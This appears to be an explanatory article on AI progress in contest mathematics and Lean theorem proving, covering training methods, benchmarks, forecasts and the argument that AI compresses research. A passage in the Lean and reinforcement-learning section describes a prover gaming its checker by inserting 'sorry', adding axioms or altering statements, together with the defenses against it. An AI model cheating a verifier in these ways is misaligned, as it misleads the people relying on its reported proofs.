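# AI progress in competition mathematics and formal theorem proving, 2024 to 2025

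## Mathematics contests, proof assistants and how provers are trained

Competition mathematics involves solving hard, self-contained problems within a time limit. Formal theorem proving involves writing proofs in a language that a computer can check. AI researchers have combined the two because contest problems are a convenient test of how well a program reasons, and a proof checker can reliably verify the program's proofs.

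Systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, improved quickly at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In July 2024, a pair of its programs earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. In July 2025, a different kind of system earned 35, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) compare the two results in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages first, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system read the official problems directly and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose within the 4.5 hours that human contestants get.

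The record is also relevant to how much AI could speed up research. Some people expect that AI able to replace human researchers will fit decades of progress into years, with the largest speed-up in fields that need no laboratory, such as mathematics.

### The contests

Each country sends up to six contestants to the IMO. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems without books, calculators or computers. Every problem requires a proof. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum score is 42.

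Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), a team's own leaders assess its scripts, and coordinators supplied by the host country assess them independently. Both sides use a marking scheme that the jury, made up of the team leaders, approved before the contest. They then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

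The jury normally gives medals to at most half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold varies with the difficulty of the paper. In 2024 it was 29, one point above DeepMind's total. Proposed problems should be new and may not have appeared in any other competition, so their solutions can't be in the training data of a model that attempts the paper as soon as it comes out.

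The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is a contest for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. It has twelve problems, A1 to A6 in a three-hour morning session and B1 to B6 in a three-hour afternoon session. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the contest, and its *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025) require students to present "all necessary steps of a proof". Each problem is worth 10 points, according to Rutgers' *General information about the Putnam Exam*, for a total of 120. Among the 4,335 students who took the December 2025 exam, the top score was 110, the average was about 10 and the median was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

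The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a step towards the US Olympiad team, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and the score is the number of correct answers. AIME is convenient for AI developers because a short script can mark it, but the script can't check the reasoning behind an answer.

### What it takes to check a solution

Checking a final answer needs only the correct answer and a comparison, but people and programs can reach right answers through unsound reasoning. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, and someone who had tried those forty cases might well conclude that it is always prime. At n = 40 it equals 1681, which is 41 × 41. In contest problems, a pattern in the small cases often does continue, so a solver who assumes it will can get full marks on AIME without proving anything.

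Judging a natural-language proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, requires a reader who can follow the argument and notice what is missing. A wrong proof can look very much like a right one, since the only error may be in a step introduced with "clearly" and never justified. Judging is slow, and few people can do it at Olympiad level. A language model can judge proofs instead, but its verdicts are only as reliable as the model. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's 2024 prover, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call rigorous checking of natural-language reasoning an active research challenge and note that the automated judges in use "cannot be fully trusted".

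Checking a formal proof doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. The writer states each step in a programming language, and a program either accepts or rejects the whole proof. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) estimate that a person might need ten times as long to write a formal proof as an informal one.

### How Lean works

Most of the systems in this history write their formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. The Lean FRO, a non-profit, has led its development since 2023. Isabelle and Rocq are older proof assistants.

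Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and its proofs as the terms of that type. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and a term is a particular piece of data or code that belongs to a type. According to Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, proving a statement p means exhibiting a term t of type p. A proof of "P and Q" (P ∧ Q) is a pair consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" (P → Q) is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean can therefore check a proof by type-checking it, much as a compiler catches a program that tries to multiply a number by a name.

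Writing the term for a serious theorem by hand would be miserable. Users mostly write tactics instead, short commands that build the term piece by piece while Lean displays what remains to prove. Here is a complete proof that P and Q implies Q and P:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and declares P and Q to be propositions. The statement comes after the second colon. The word `by` announces that tactics follow. At this point Lean displays a single goal, with the symbol ⊢ in front of the thing to be proved:

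```
⊢ P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
```

The tactic `intro h` does what a mathematician does in writing "suppose P and Q". It moves the left-hand side into the list of assumptions and labels it `h`:

```
h : P ∧ Q
⊢ Q ∧ P
```

Proving an "and" requires proving both halves, so `constructor` splits the goal into two, ⊢ Q and ⊢ P, with `h` available in each. Since `h` is a pair, `h.right` is its second part, a proof of Q, and the next line uses `exact` to close the first goal with it. The last line closes the second goal in the same way with `h.left`, a proof of P, which completes the proof. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would report an error, because a proof of P does not have type Q.

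The tactics have essentially built the term `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes a pair and returns it in reverse order. A user could have typed this term directly. Lean's *Tactics* compares tactics to the instructions in an informal proof ("unfold the definition, apply the previous lemma"), which show a reader how to find the argument.

The final term goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks terms. This division of labour is the reason to trust the system. Tactics can be large, clever and full of bugs, but according to Lean's reference manual such bugs do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever term a tactic produces. The kernel itself could still have a bug, and independent checkers help guard against that. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative checker for the current version of Lean. It ran 20 to 50 percent slower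 than the official one and could recheck Lean's entire mathematical library. Several more checkers now exist, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which runs competing checkers on that library, lists one that accepts all 112 million lines of exported proof in 63 seconds.

Lean users can also type `sorry` in place of any proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so they can outline an argument and fill in the gaps later. Lean records a `sorry` as an extra axiom, an assumption that nobody has proved. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier lemmas, so it reveals any `sorry` the theorem relies on, even one several files away.

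Most formal proofs build on earlier work. Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers began in 2017, holds the definitions and theorems that people have already formalized, and a new proof can use any of them. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. The library's coverage limits what provers can do in practice. If Mathlib lacks a subject's basic definitions, someone has to write them before a prover can be given the problem.

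### How a program learns to prove

Most modern provers begin as language models, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Hubert and colleagues used about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of worked examples of the task. For this stage, they used about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, each consisting of a Lean display like the ones above and the tactic a human used next.

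A network trained this way imitates its examples. Going beyond them requires reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind successful ones more likely. This works without anyone knowing a proof in advance. Applying the same method to general language models produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

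In RL, a model learns almost nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails, so developers need a great many problems, including plenty that are just within the model's reach. People have formalized only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist in prose. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language, supplies more. For training, the translations needn't always be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.

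Proving a theorem in Lean is also a little like playing a board game. The displayed goals are the position, and each tactic is a move. In tree search, the network proposes several tactics and estimates how much work would remain after each, and a search program explores the better branches and abandons dead ends. The search needs only one working tactic for each goal, but unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a goal in two, as `constructor` does above, and the search must then prove both resulting goals. Some provers instead write a whole proof at once, submit it to Lean and try again if it fails.

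Longer searches, repeated attempts and longer reasoning are all forms of test-time compute, which is computation spent on a problem after training is over. When Hubert and colleagues raised the search budget from two minutes to twelve hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips, their prover's success rate on a set of Putnam problems rose from 27.9 to 39.4 percent. One of the most compute-intensive forms is test-time RL, in which the prover is trained further on variants of the specific problem it is trying to solve.

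Lean suits reinforcement learning for two reasons. It can check millions of attempted proofs without human involvement, including for problems with no known solution. It also makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not the developers intended it. An answer key rewards lucky guesses, and a language model acting as judge may reward prose that only sounds rigorous, whereas Lean's kernel accepts only valid proof terms.

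A program could get around the kernel by inserting a `sorry`, declaring a convenient axiom or altering the statement. DeepMind's training setup rejected any tactic that left a `sorry` behind and sent each finished proof to the kernel. The Lean manual's validation chapter puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious code. For high-stakes cases it recommends Comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. Lean FRO's *About* dates Comparator's launch to June 2026. "Very hard to fake" therefore seems a fair description of the reward, provided the formal statement means what its author intended, which no checker can confirm.

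### Benchmarks and pass@k

Researchers compare provers on fixed sets of formal problems, and two sets are especially common. One is miniF2F, which has 488 problems, mostly at high-school level, from contests that include AIME and the IMO. Each problem is stated in both prose and formal language. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 formal statements that were unprovable as written and many that were easier than the original problems, and they corrected more than 300 in all. Some developers report scores on a corrected version and others on the original, so small differences between published scores mean little.

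PutnamBench contains formal statements of problems from the Putnam competition, so it draws on undergraduate mathematics and is much harder. Hubert and colleagues kept its problems from even-numbered years since 1990 out of training and tested on those. Other groups usually report results on the full set, which is another reason to be careful when comparing scores.

Scores on either benchmark depend heavily on how many tries the prover gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

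1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a prover has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 48 percent in 32 attempts and 92 percent in 128. Scores on real benchmarks rise more slowly because they include problems the prover has practically no chance of solving, where extra attempts rarely help. Still, comparing one prover's pass@128 score with another's pass@1 score shows very little about which is better.

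Making many attempts is a legitimate strategy for formal proofs because Lean can identify one that works with very little computation. A prover that writes in prose can also make 128 attempts, but it has to choose which one to submit without Lean's check.

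## The argument that AI compresses research, and what it predicts for mathematics

The compression argument gives reasons to expect AI to fit decades of research into years. If it is right, mathematics should be one of the first fields to show the effect.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a detailed version of this argument, starting from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by at most about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's contribution, measured as the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much, grows about 25-fold a year.

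The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, cost about $0.04. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers put both gains into running more copies of a model, they can run 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many each year. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse call it reasonable to assume that research effort rises in line with the number of copies, but they accept that others may disagree. Falling costs for a given score on a multiple-choice test are also limited evidence about research, and the argument needs costs to fall at a similar rate for models that can do research.

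Making a century of progress in ten years would take much more than ten times the effort, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first and people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Using a standard growth model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. At 4 percent a year, human effort would grow about fifty-fold in a century. To fit the same total work into ten years, effort that starts at today's level would have to end several hundred times higher.

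At 25-fold a year, AI effort would grow 625-fold in two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case, which begins when AI's total research effort matches that of all human researchers. They assume that training runs can't get any larger, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent. Effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. That is about a thousand times the requirement, even after they raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

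The conclusion can therefore hold even if the growth rates are far off. It depends much more on the assumption that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to vary by field, with a larger speed-up in fields that reasoning or simulation can advance, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and a smaller one in fields such as high-energy physics and drug development. They suggest that an AI researcher could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is only five years old.

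### What holds research back when thinking is cheap

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks what would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can prove unsolved theorems. Borrowing a concept from economics, he argues that more intelligence can add little to a field when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

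Amodei lists five such things: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems that are inherently complex or chaotic, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. For biology, he guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and many must be done in sequence.

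Amodei makes no predictions about mathematics, but his list of limits suggests that it should go faster than biology, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow. A proof may depend on a definition that no one has thought of yet, but an AI system could work through a long sequence of such steps at its own pace. Some of the limits remain. A problem may have no proof short enough to find, and if journals insist on human referees, the time they take will delay publication.

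AI research itself is a less clean case, although the most dramatic forecasts are about it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. Algorithms have been getting more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so a decade of progress would be a 100,000-fold gain. He imagines the equivalent of 100 million human researchers doing this work, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory.

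That is roughly a million times more effort, and he expects it to produce a tenfold acceleration. Limited computing power explains most of the gap. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than people would. Aschenbrenner thinks they would use the chips at least ten times more efficiently, by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments more carefully. His friend James Bradbury raised a good question: if more researchers would speed up AI so much, why do the tens of thousands in universities contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories?

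AI researchers have been divided on whether such an acceleration would happen. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys since 2016.

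By late 2026, mathematics had become part of the argument that AI compresses research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how he changed his mind over three months, partly from watching AI's progress in fields where a program can verify the answers. He now expects the automation of AI research to compress a great deal of progress into a single year. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20 percent.

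### The bottleneck objection

Economists tend to expect much smaller gains, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. Suppose a research project takes one year, and thinking accounts for a fraction f of that time. The rest goes to things that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, that part takes f/s of a year and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

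S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, a field where thinking takes 95 percent of the time speeds up about 17-fold, while one where it takes 30 percent speeds up only about 1.4-fold.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
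|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes up a fraction f of research time, then even instant thinking can't speed up research by more than 1/(1 − f). A tenfold speed-up, which would fit a century of research into a decade, requires thinking to take up at least 90 percent of the time. Above that level, small differences in f have large effects. A mathematician who spends 1 percent of a project on work AI can't speed up could gain five times as much from very fast AI as one who spends 10 percent.

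In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a more general model, which treats research as a set of tasks and describes how strongly the weakest ones hold back the result. A parameter, θ, sets the kind of average that combines the tasks. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a huge improvement in one task can make up for no improvement in another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and low values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. Jones cites estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, all of them negative, with a median of about −1. Those estimates came from differences between the people on a project, so they may not apply to machines.

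The model is more optimistic than the simple formula in one respect, because it lets a laboratory reallocate its budget. Suppose θ is −1, two-thirds of a research budget goes on human work, and AI automates 90 percent of the human tasks, performing them and the existing machine tasks infinitely well. The remaining human tasks account for one-fifteenth of the original budget. If spending on them stayed the same, research would speed up 15-fold. But the laboratory can now spend its whole budget on them, which speeds research up by another factor of 15, making it 225 times faster in all. If AI automates only a quarter of the human tasks, the speedup is at most fourfold.

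This assumes that money can buy more of whatever is scarce. Often it can, since a company can hire technicians or build a second laboratory. But money can't do much to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or quickly produce more people who understand a specialized area of number theory well enough to referee a paper in it.

Jones and the proponents of the compression argument agree on what to expect in mathematics but differ more over the wider economy. Jones names pure mathematics and software design as areas where thinking is nearly the whole job, so superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. In reply to the bottleneck objection, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and similar fields could produce a century's worth even if medicine stood still. Jones thinks the slow fields would count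 for more than the fast ones in that average too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model how such bottlenecks restrain growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their estimate that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040.

A large speed-up in mathematics would therefore be little evidence that AI would speed up medicine as much. But if AI could do everything mathematicians do and mathematics still advanced at its old pace, the case that AI will compress research in slower fields would look very weak.

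The remaining question is how large f is in mathematics. Much of a mathematician's work depends on other people, who referee papers, explain their methods and decide which problems deserve attention. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Suppose a proof takes twelve months to find, and other experts then need eight months to read and accept it. If AI speeds up only the search, f is 0.6 and the whole process can become at most 2.5 times faster. Lean could remove most of the checking time for a formal proof, but a person or an AI would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and to choose the next problem. The fraction f is close to 1 only if AI can do these jobs as well.

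### Three speeds

Discussions of AI and mathematics often merge three rates: how fast AI improves at mathematics, how fast new mathematics appears, and how fast people come to understand and use it. The research institute Epoch AI separated some of these questions in an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, asking both which problems AI can solve and whether there is convincing evidence that AI is speeding up mathematical research.

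Contest scores and benchmarks measure how fast AI improves, preferably with the cost and number of attempts held fixed. Comparing results with forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal, some made years in advance, shows whether progress came sooner than people expected. Steady gains on new and harder problems would support the compression argument, and a long plateau despite more computing power would count against it. But rapid improvement is one of the argument's premises, and confirming it doesn't establish the conclusion, because an AI system could go from a silver medal to a perfect score without proving any theorem that is new to mathematics.

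**How fast new mathematics appears.** The prediction applies most directly to this rate. A century in a decade means about ten years of ordinary progress every year. A good test would take a list of problems that mathematicians agreed were important before AI attempted them, and compare how many are solved each year with how many used to be. Counting papers would be a poor test, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything important. The list of problems has to include the failures, because a developer that tries a thousand problems and announces the ten it solved can make progress look much faster than it is. Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao has a chapter on selection bias in reported AI discoveries.

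The argument would gain support if old problems across many branches of mathematics were solved at several times the previous rate, and if that rate continued after the easier ones were solved. New theories that other researchers build on would be stronger evidence, but they take longer to judge. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, has a chapter on how it can take a century to check a conceptual breakthrough. The clearest evidence against the argument would be several years in which AI could do a mathematician's whole job but important results still came at the old rate. A short burst of results would be harder to interpret, because AI might solve the problems that existing methods can reach and then slow down. That would still be a large one-time gain.

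**How fast people understand and use a proof.** After a proof appears, one can measure how long others take to simplify it, teach it or apply its methods elsewhere. If these delays shrank along with the time needed to find proofs, AI would be compressing mathematics as a body of human knowledge. A growing stock of correct theorems that nobody could explain would suggest that it was not. At a live recording of Quanta's *The Joy of Why* (2026) at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, speakers discussing what mathematicians value turned to what proof and understanding mean.

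MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to lag behind. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology advanced as usual but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their version of the argument therefore allows for slow human understanding, as long as AI could keep producing mathematics without it. If people had to understand each result before anyone could choose the next problem, the time this took would become part of the 1 − f in the formula and limit the production of new mathematics too.

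### Before AI can replace researchers

The argument concerns AI that can substitute for human researchers. In late November 2026, Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it is totally wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and that the models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. Gains made before AI can fully replace researchers are therefore an indirect test of the argument.

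The early stages of this growth are also easy to misread. Suppose AI contributes 1 unit of research effort in a field where people contribute 100, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year while theirs stays the same. The total rises from 101 to 125 in the first year, which would be hard to detect in the number of theorems, and to 725 in the second. A modest effect on mathematics while AI is still an assistant is therefore equally compatible with a very large effect soon afterwards and with the bottleneck objection, under which the effect stays modest because the remaining human tasks set the pace.

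A large early effect would be more informative. It would mean that mathematics can speed up a great deal while people still choose many of the problems and judge the results, so these tasks must take up less of the time than the bottleneck objection suggests. The effect wouldn't show how long the acceleration could last, or whether AI could eventually do without people.

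## Before 2024: early neural provers and the forecasts of an Olympiad gold

In 2020, OpenAI connected a language model to a proof checker to build GPT-f. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) suspected that automated provers fell short of people largely because they couldn't come up with new mathematical expressions, which language models routinely produce.

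GPT-f worked in Metamath, a minimal proof language in which every step substitutes expressions into an earlier theorem or axiom. Under one such theorem, two things are equal if both equal a third. To use it in a proof that 3 + 2 = 5, the GPT-f paper's example, a prover has to supply the third thing, 4 + 1, which does not appear in the goal. GPT-f sampled 32 possible steps for each goal, and a checker discarded the invalid ones. The search then continued from the goals that the model had reached with the most confidence.

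GPT-f proved 56 percent of a set of Metamath theorems kept out of its training, compared with 21 percent for the best earlier system. The Metamath community also accepted some of GPT-f's short new proofs into the main library. As far as Polu and Sutskever knew, no deep-learning system had contributed to a formal library before.

### Too few problems

GPT-f had about 38,000 proofs to learn from, which is very little for a language model, and few of them resembled contest problems. Chess and Go programs had stopped needing human examples by playing against themselves, which always gave them an opponent of the right strength. A prover has no opponent, and if a statement is too hard for it, there is no obvious way to generate an easier one to practise on.

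Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, got around this with expert iteration, now working in Lean:

1. The model searches for proofs of a large collection of statements.
2. The developers keep the searches that succeed.
3. They retrain the model on everything it has proved so far, together with the human proofs.
4. The new model tries the whole collection again.

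Each round enables the model to prove slightly harder statements, as long as the collection has a good spread of difficulty. The team needed only the statements, which are far easier to write than formal proofs. In one test, the researchers generated 5,600 inequalities of graded difficulty. Expert iteration eventually proved six at the hardest level, while a model that made repeated attempts without retraining proved none of those.

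To prepare the model for contest problems, the team formalized 327 exercises by hand, mostly from textbooks for young competitors, and the model proved 100 of them. It then solved 36.6 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each, or 29.6 percent with one. The problems it solved across the whole benchmark included 26 from the AMC 12, a multiple-choice contest for US high-school students, six from AIME and two adapted from the IMO, one of which was much weaker than the original. Polu and colleagues thought the main limitation was that the model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, and they described it as very far from competitive with the best students.

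They also suggested that autoformalization might one day supply such statements in bulk.

### Too many next steps

The other obstacle was the number of possible moves. Unlike a chess position, a Lean goal allows infinitely many, because a tactic can contain any expression or introduce any intermediate lemma. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is short once someone thinks of multiplying all the known primes together and adding 1. "You cannot get computers to get that idea," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine.

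Sampling tactics from a language model makes the choice manageable, but *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes two remaining problems. If every sampled tactic fails, the failures give no information about where to search next. A poor tactic can also leave a goal that is impossible to prove, whereas a poor chess move often leaves a playable game. The search may then waste much of its budget on the impossible goal.

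HyperTree Proof Search, developed mainly at Meta, dealt with the second problem by judging a whole partial proof at once. Starting from the theorem, the program picks a promising tactic, then picks one for every goal that the first tactic created, and continues until it reaches goals it hasn't explored. It tries new tactics on all of them. The network also estimates the chance that each remaining goal is provable. Because a tactic helps only if all the goals it creates can be proved, the program multiplies their values:

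v(goal) = v(subgoal 1) × v(subgoal 2) × …

The program multiplies the estimated chances of proving each subgoal a tactic creates, so a tactic with two subgoals at 0.9 and 0.1 has a value of 0.09. This assumes that the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues did for simplicity. The program averages these values over repeated visits and uses them to choose where to search next. Meanwhile, the network keeps training on the results, including the goals that turned out to be dead ends.

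Their best version solved 41.0 percent of the miniF2F test problems, again with 64 attempts. It had practised on the statements, but not the proofs, in the benchmark's other half. A version without that practice solved 40.6 percent. The saving in computation was more impressive than the gain in score. A version trained for about 230 GPU-days solved 38.9 percent, more than OpenAI's model had solved after about 2,000.

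The method could handle long calculations. In a simplified environment for proving identities, it found an 82-step proof that sinh(x/2) = sinh(x)/√(2(1 + cosh x)). But *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* reports that the most accurate model of its time could prove only two of the 20 IMO problems in the miniF2F test set, both from the 1950s and 60s.

### Two public targets

Some of Lean's developers and users had already set a gold medal as their goal. Under the rules proposed for the IMO Grand Challenge, an AI system would receive each problem as a Lean statement and have to produce a Lean proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. The system would have the same time as human contestants and unlimited computing power, but no internet access, and it would receive no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the contest began. Leonardo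 de Moura, Lean's creator, told Quanta in September 2020 that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero".

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize followed in November 2023 with a $10 million fund, half of it for the first model to reach gold standard in an approved competition. To win that half, a model had to read the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that expert graders could mark. Entrants also had to follow a protocol for sharing their work publicly.

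The two projects therefore took opposite positions on formal proof, but both wanted the winning system to be public. The systems that reached gold in July 2025 were proprietary and wrote in prose. That month, in the Lean users' discussion *gdm claims gold medal*, Thaman (2025) noted that the Grand Challenge had assumed a formal system would be needed, an assumption that "turned out to be weak". Another participant proposed relaxing the rules. Buzzard, who had helped set up the challenge, replied that its whole intent had been to require proof assistants and open-source methods.

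### What forecasters expected

Several forecasters borrowed these conditions, so they also affect how the forecasts are scored. The best-known disagreement is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who had been arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. They forecast whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits and related conditions. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8 percent and recorded Yudkowsky's as 16 percent.

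Yudkowsky had complained that the open-source rule could make the prediction fail even if the technical ability existed, and he gave his figure for the ability alone. A strict reading of the Grand Challenge rules would have excluded the July 2025 results. But in the description of a prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano hoped to settle the bet on a simpler test, whether an AI built before the IMO "is able to get a gold". The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment under his original post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

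Christiano's other forecast was more accurate. He gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests, and set out a rule for identifying that problem in advance. Under this rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which neither gold-level system solved. DeepMind's 2024 system had taken days, which exceeded the time limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a larger group. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the gold that arrived in July 2025 a 2.3 percent chance, and the domain experts gave it 8.6 percent. The institute describes the question as the year in which AI would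 win an IMO gold, and it counted systems that write their proofs in prose.

The forecasting website Metaculus asked when an AI system would earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IMO. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager modelled on that question, but it deliberately leaves out the question's open-source condition. The July 2025 systems would satisfy the wager but not the Metaculus question. A late forecast on Metaculus might have reflected doubts about AI's ability, or just an expectation that companies would keep their best models private, so it would be unfair to count July 2025 as a miss for those forecasters.

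### Which way the errors ran

Every group gave gold too low a probability on the questions that were settled in July 2025. Some individuals were more optimistic. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30 percent, and another reported that they had found the prediction market at 58 percent and bet it down to 40.

The IMO was not an isolated miss. The tournament also asked about three benchmarks for language models: MATH, a set of contest problems with short answers; MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

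| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

An earlier set of forecasts had also underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who commissioned them, writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that after the first year, true performance was far into the optimistic tail of what forecasters had predicted. Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's gold-level result, had been too cautious as well. He recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

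Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. An analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, published by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, found no evidence of bias in either direction across the pooled tournament questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 81 percent. The underestimates seem to have been worst for mathematics and general language-model benchmarks in forecasts made around 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen how quickly these models would improve.

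### How much one surprise can show

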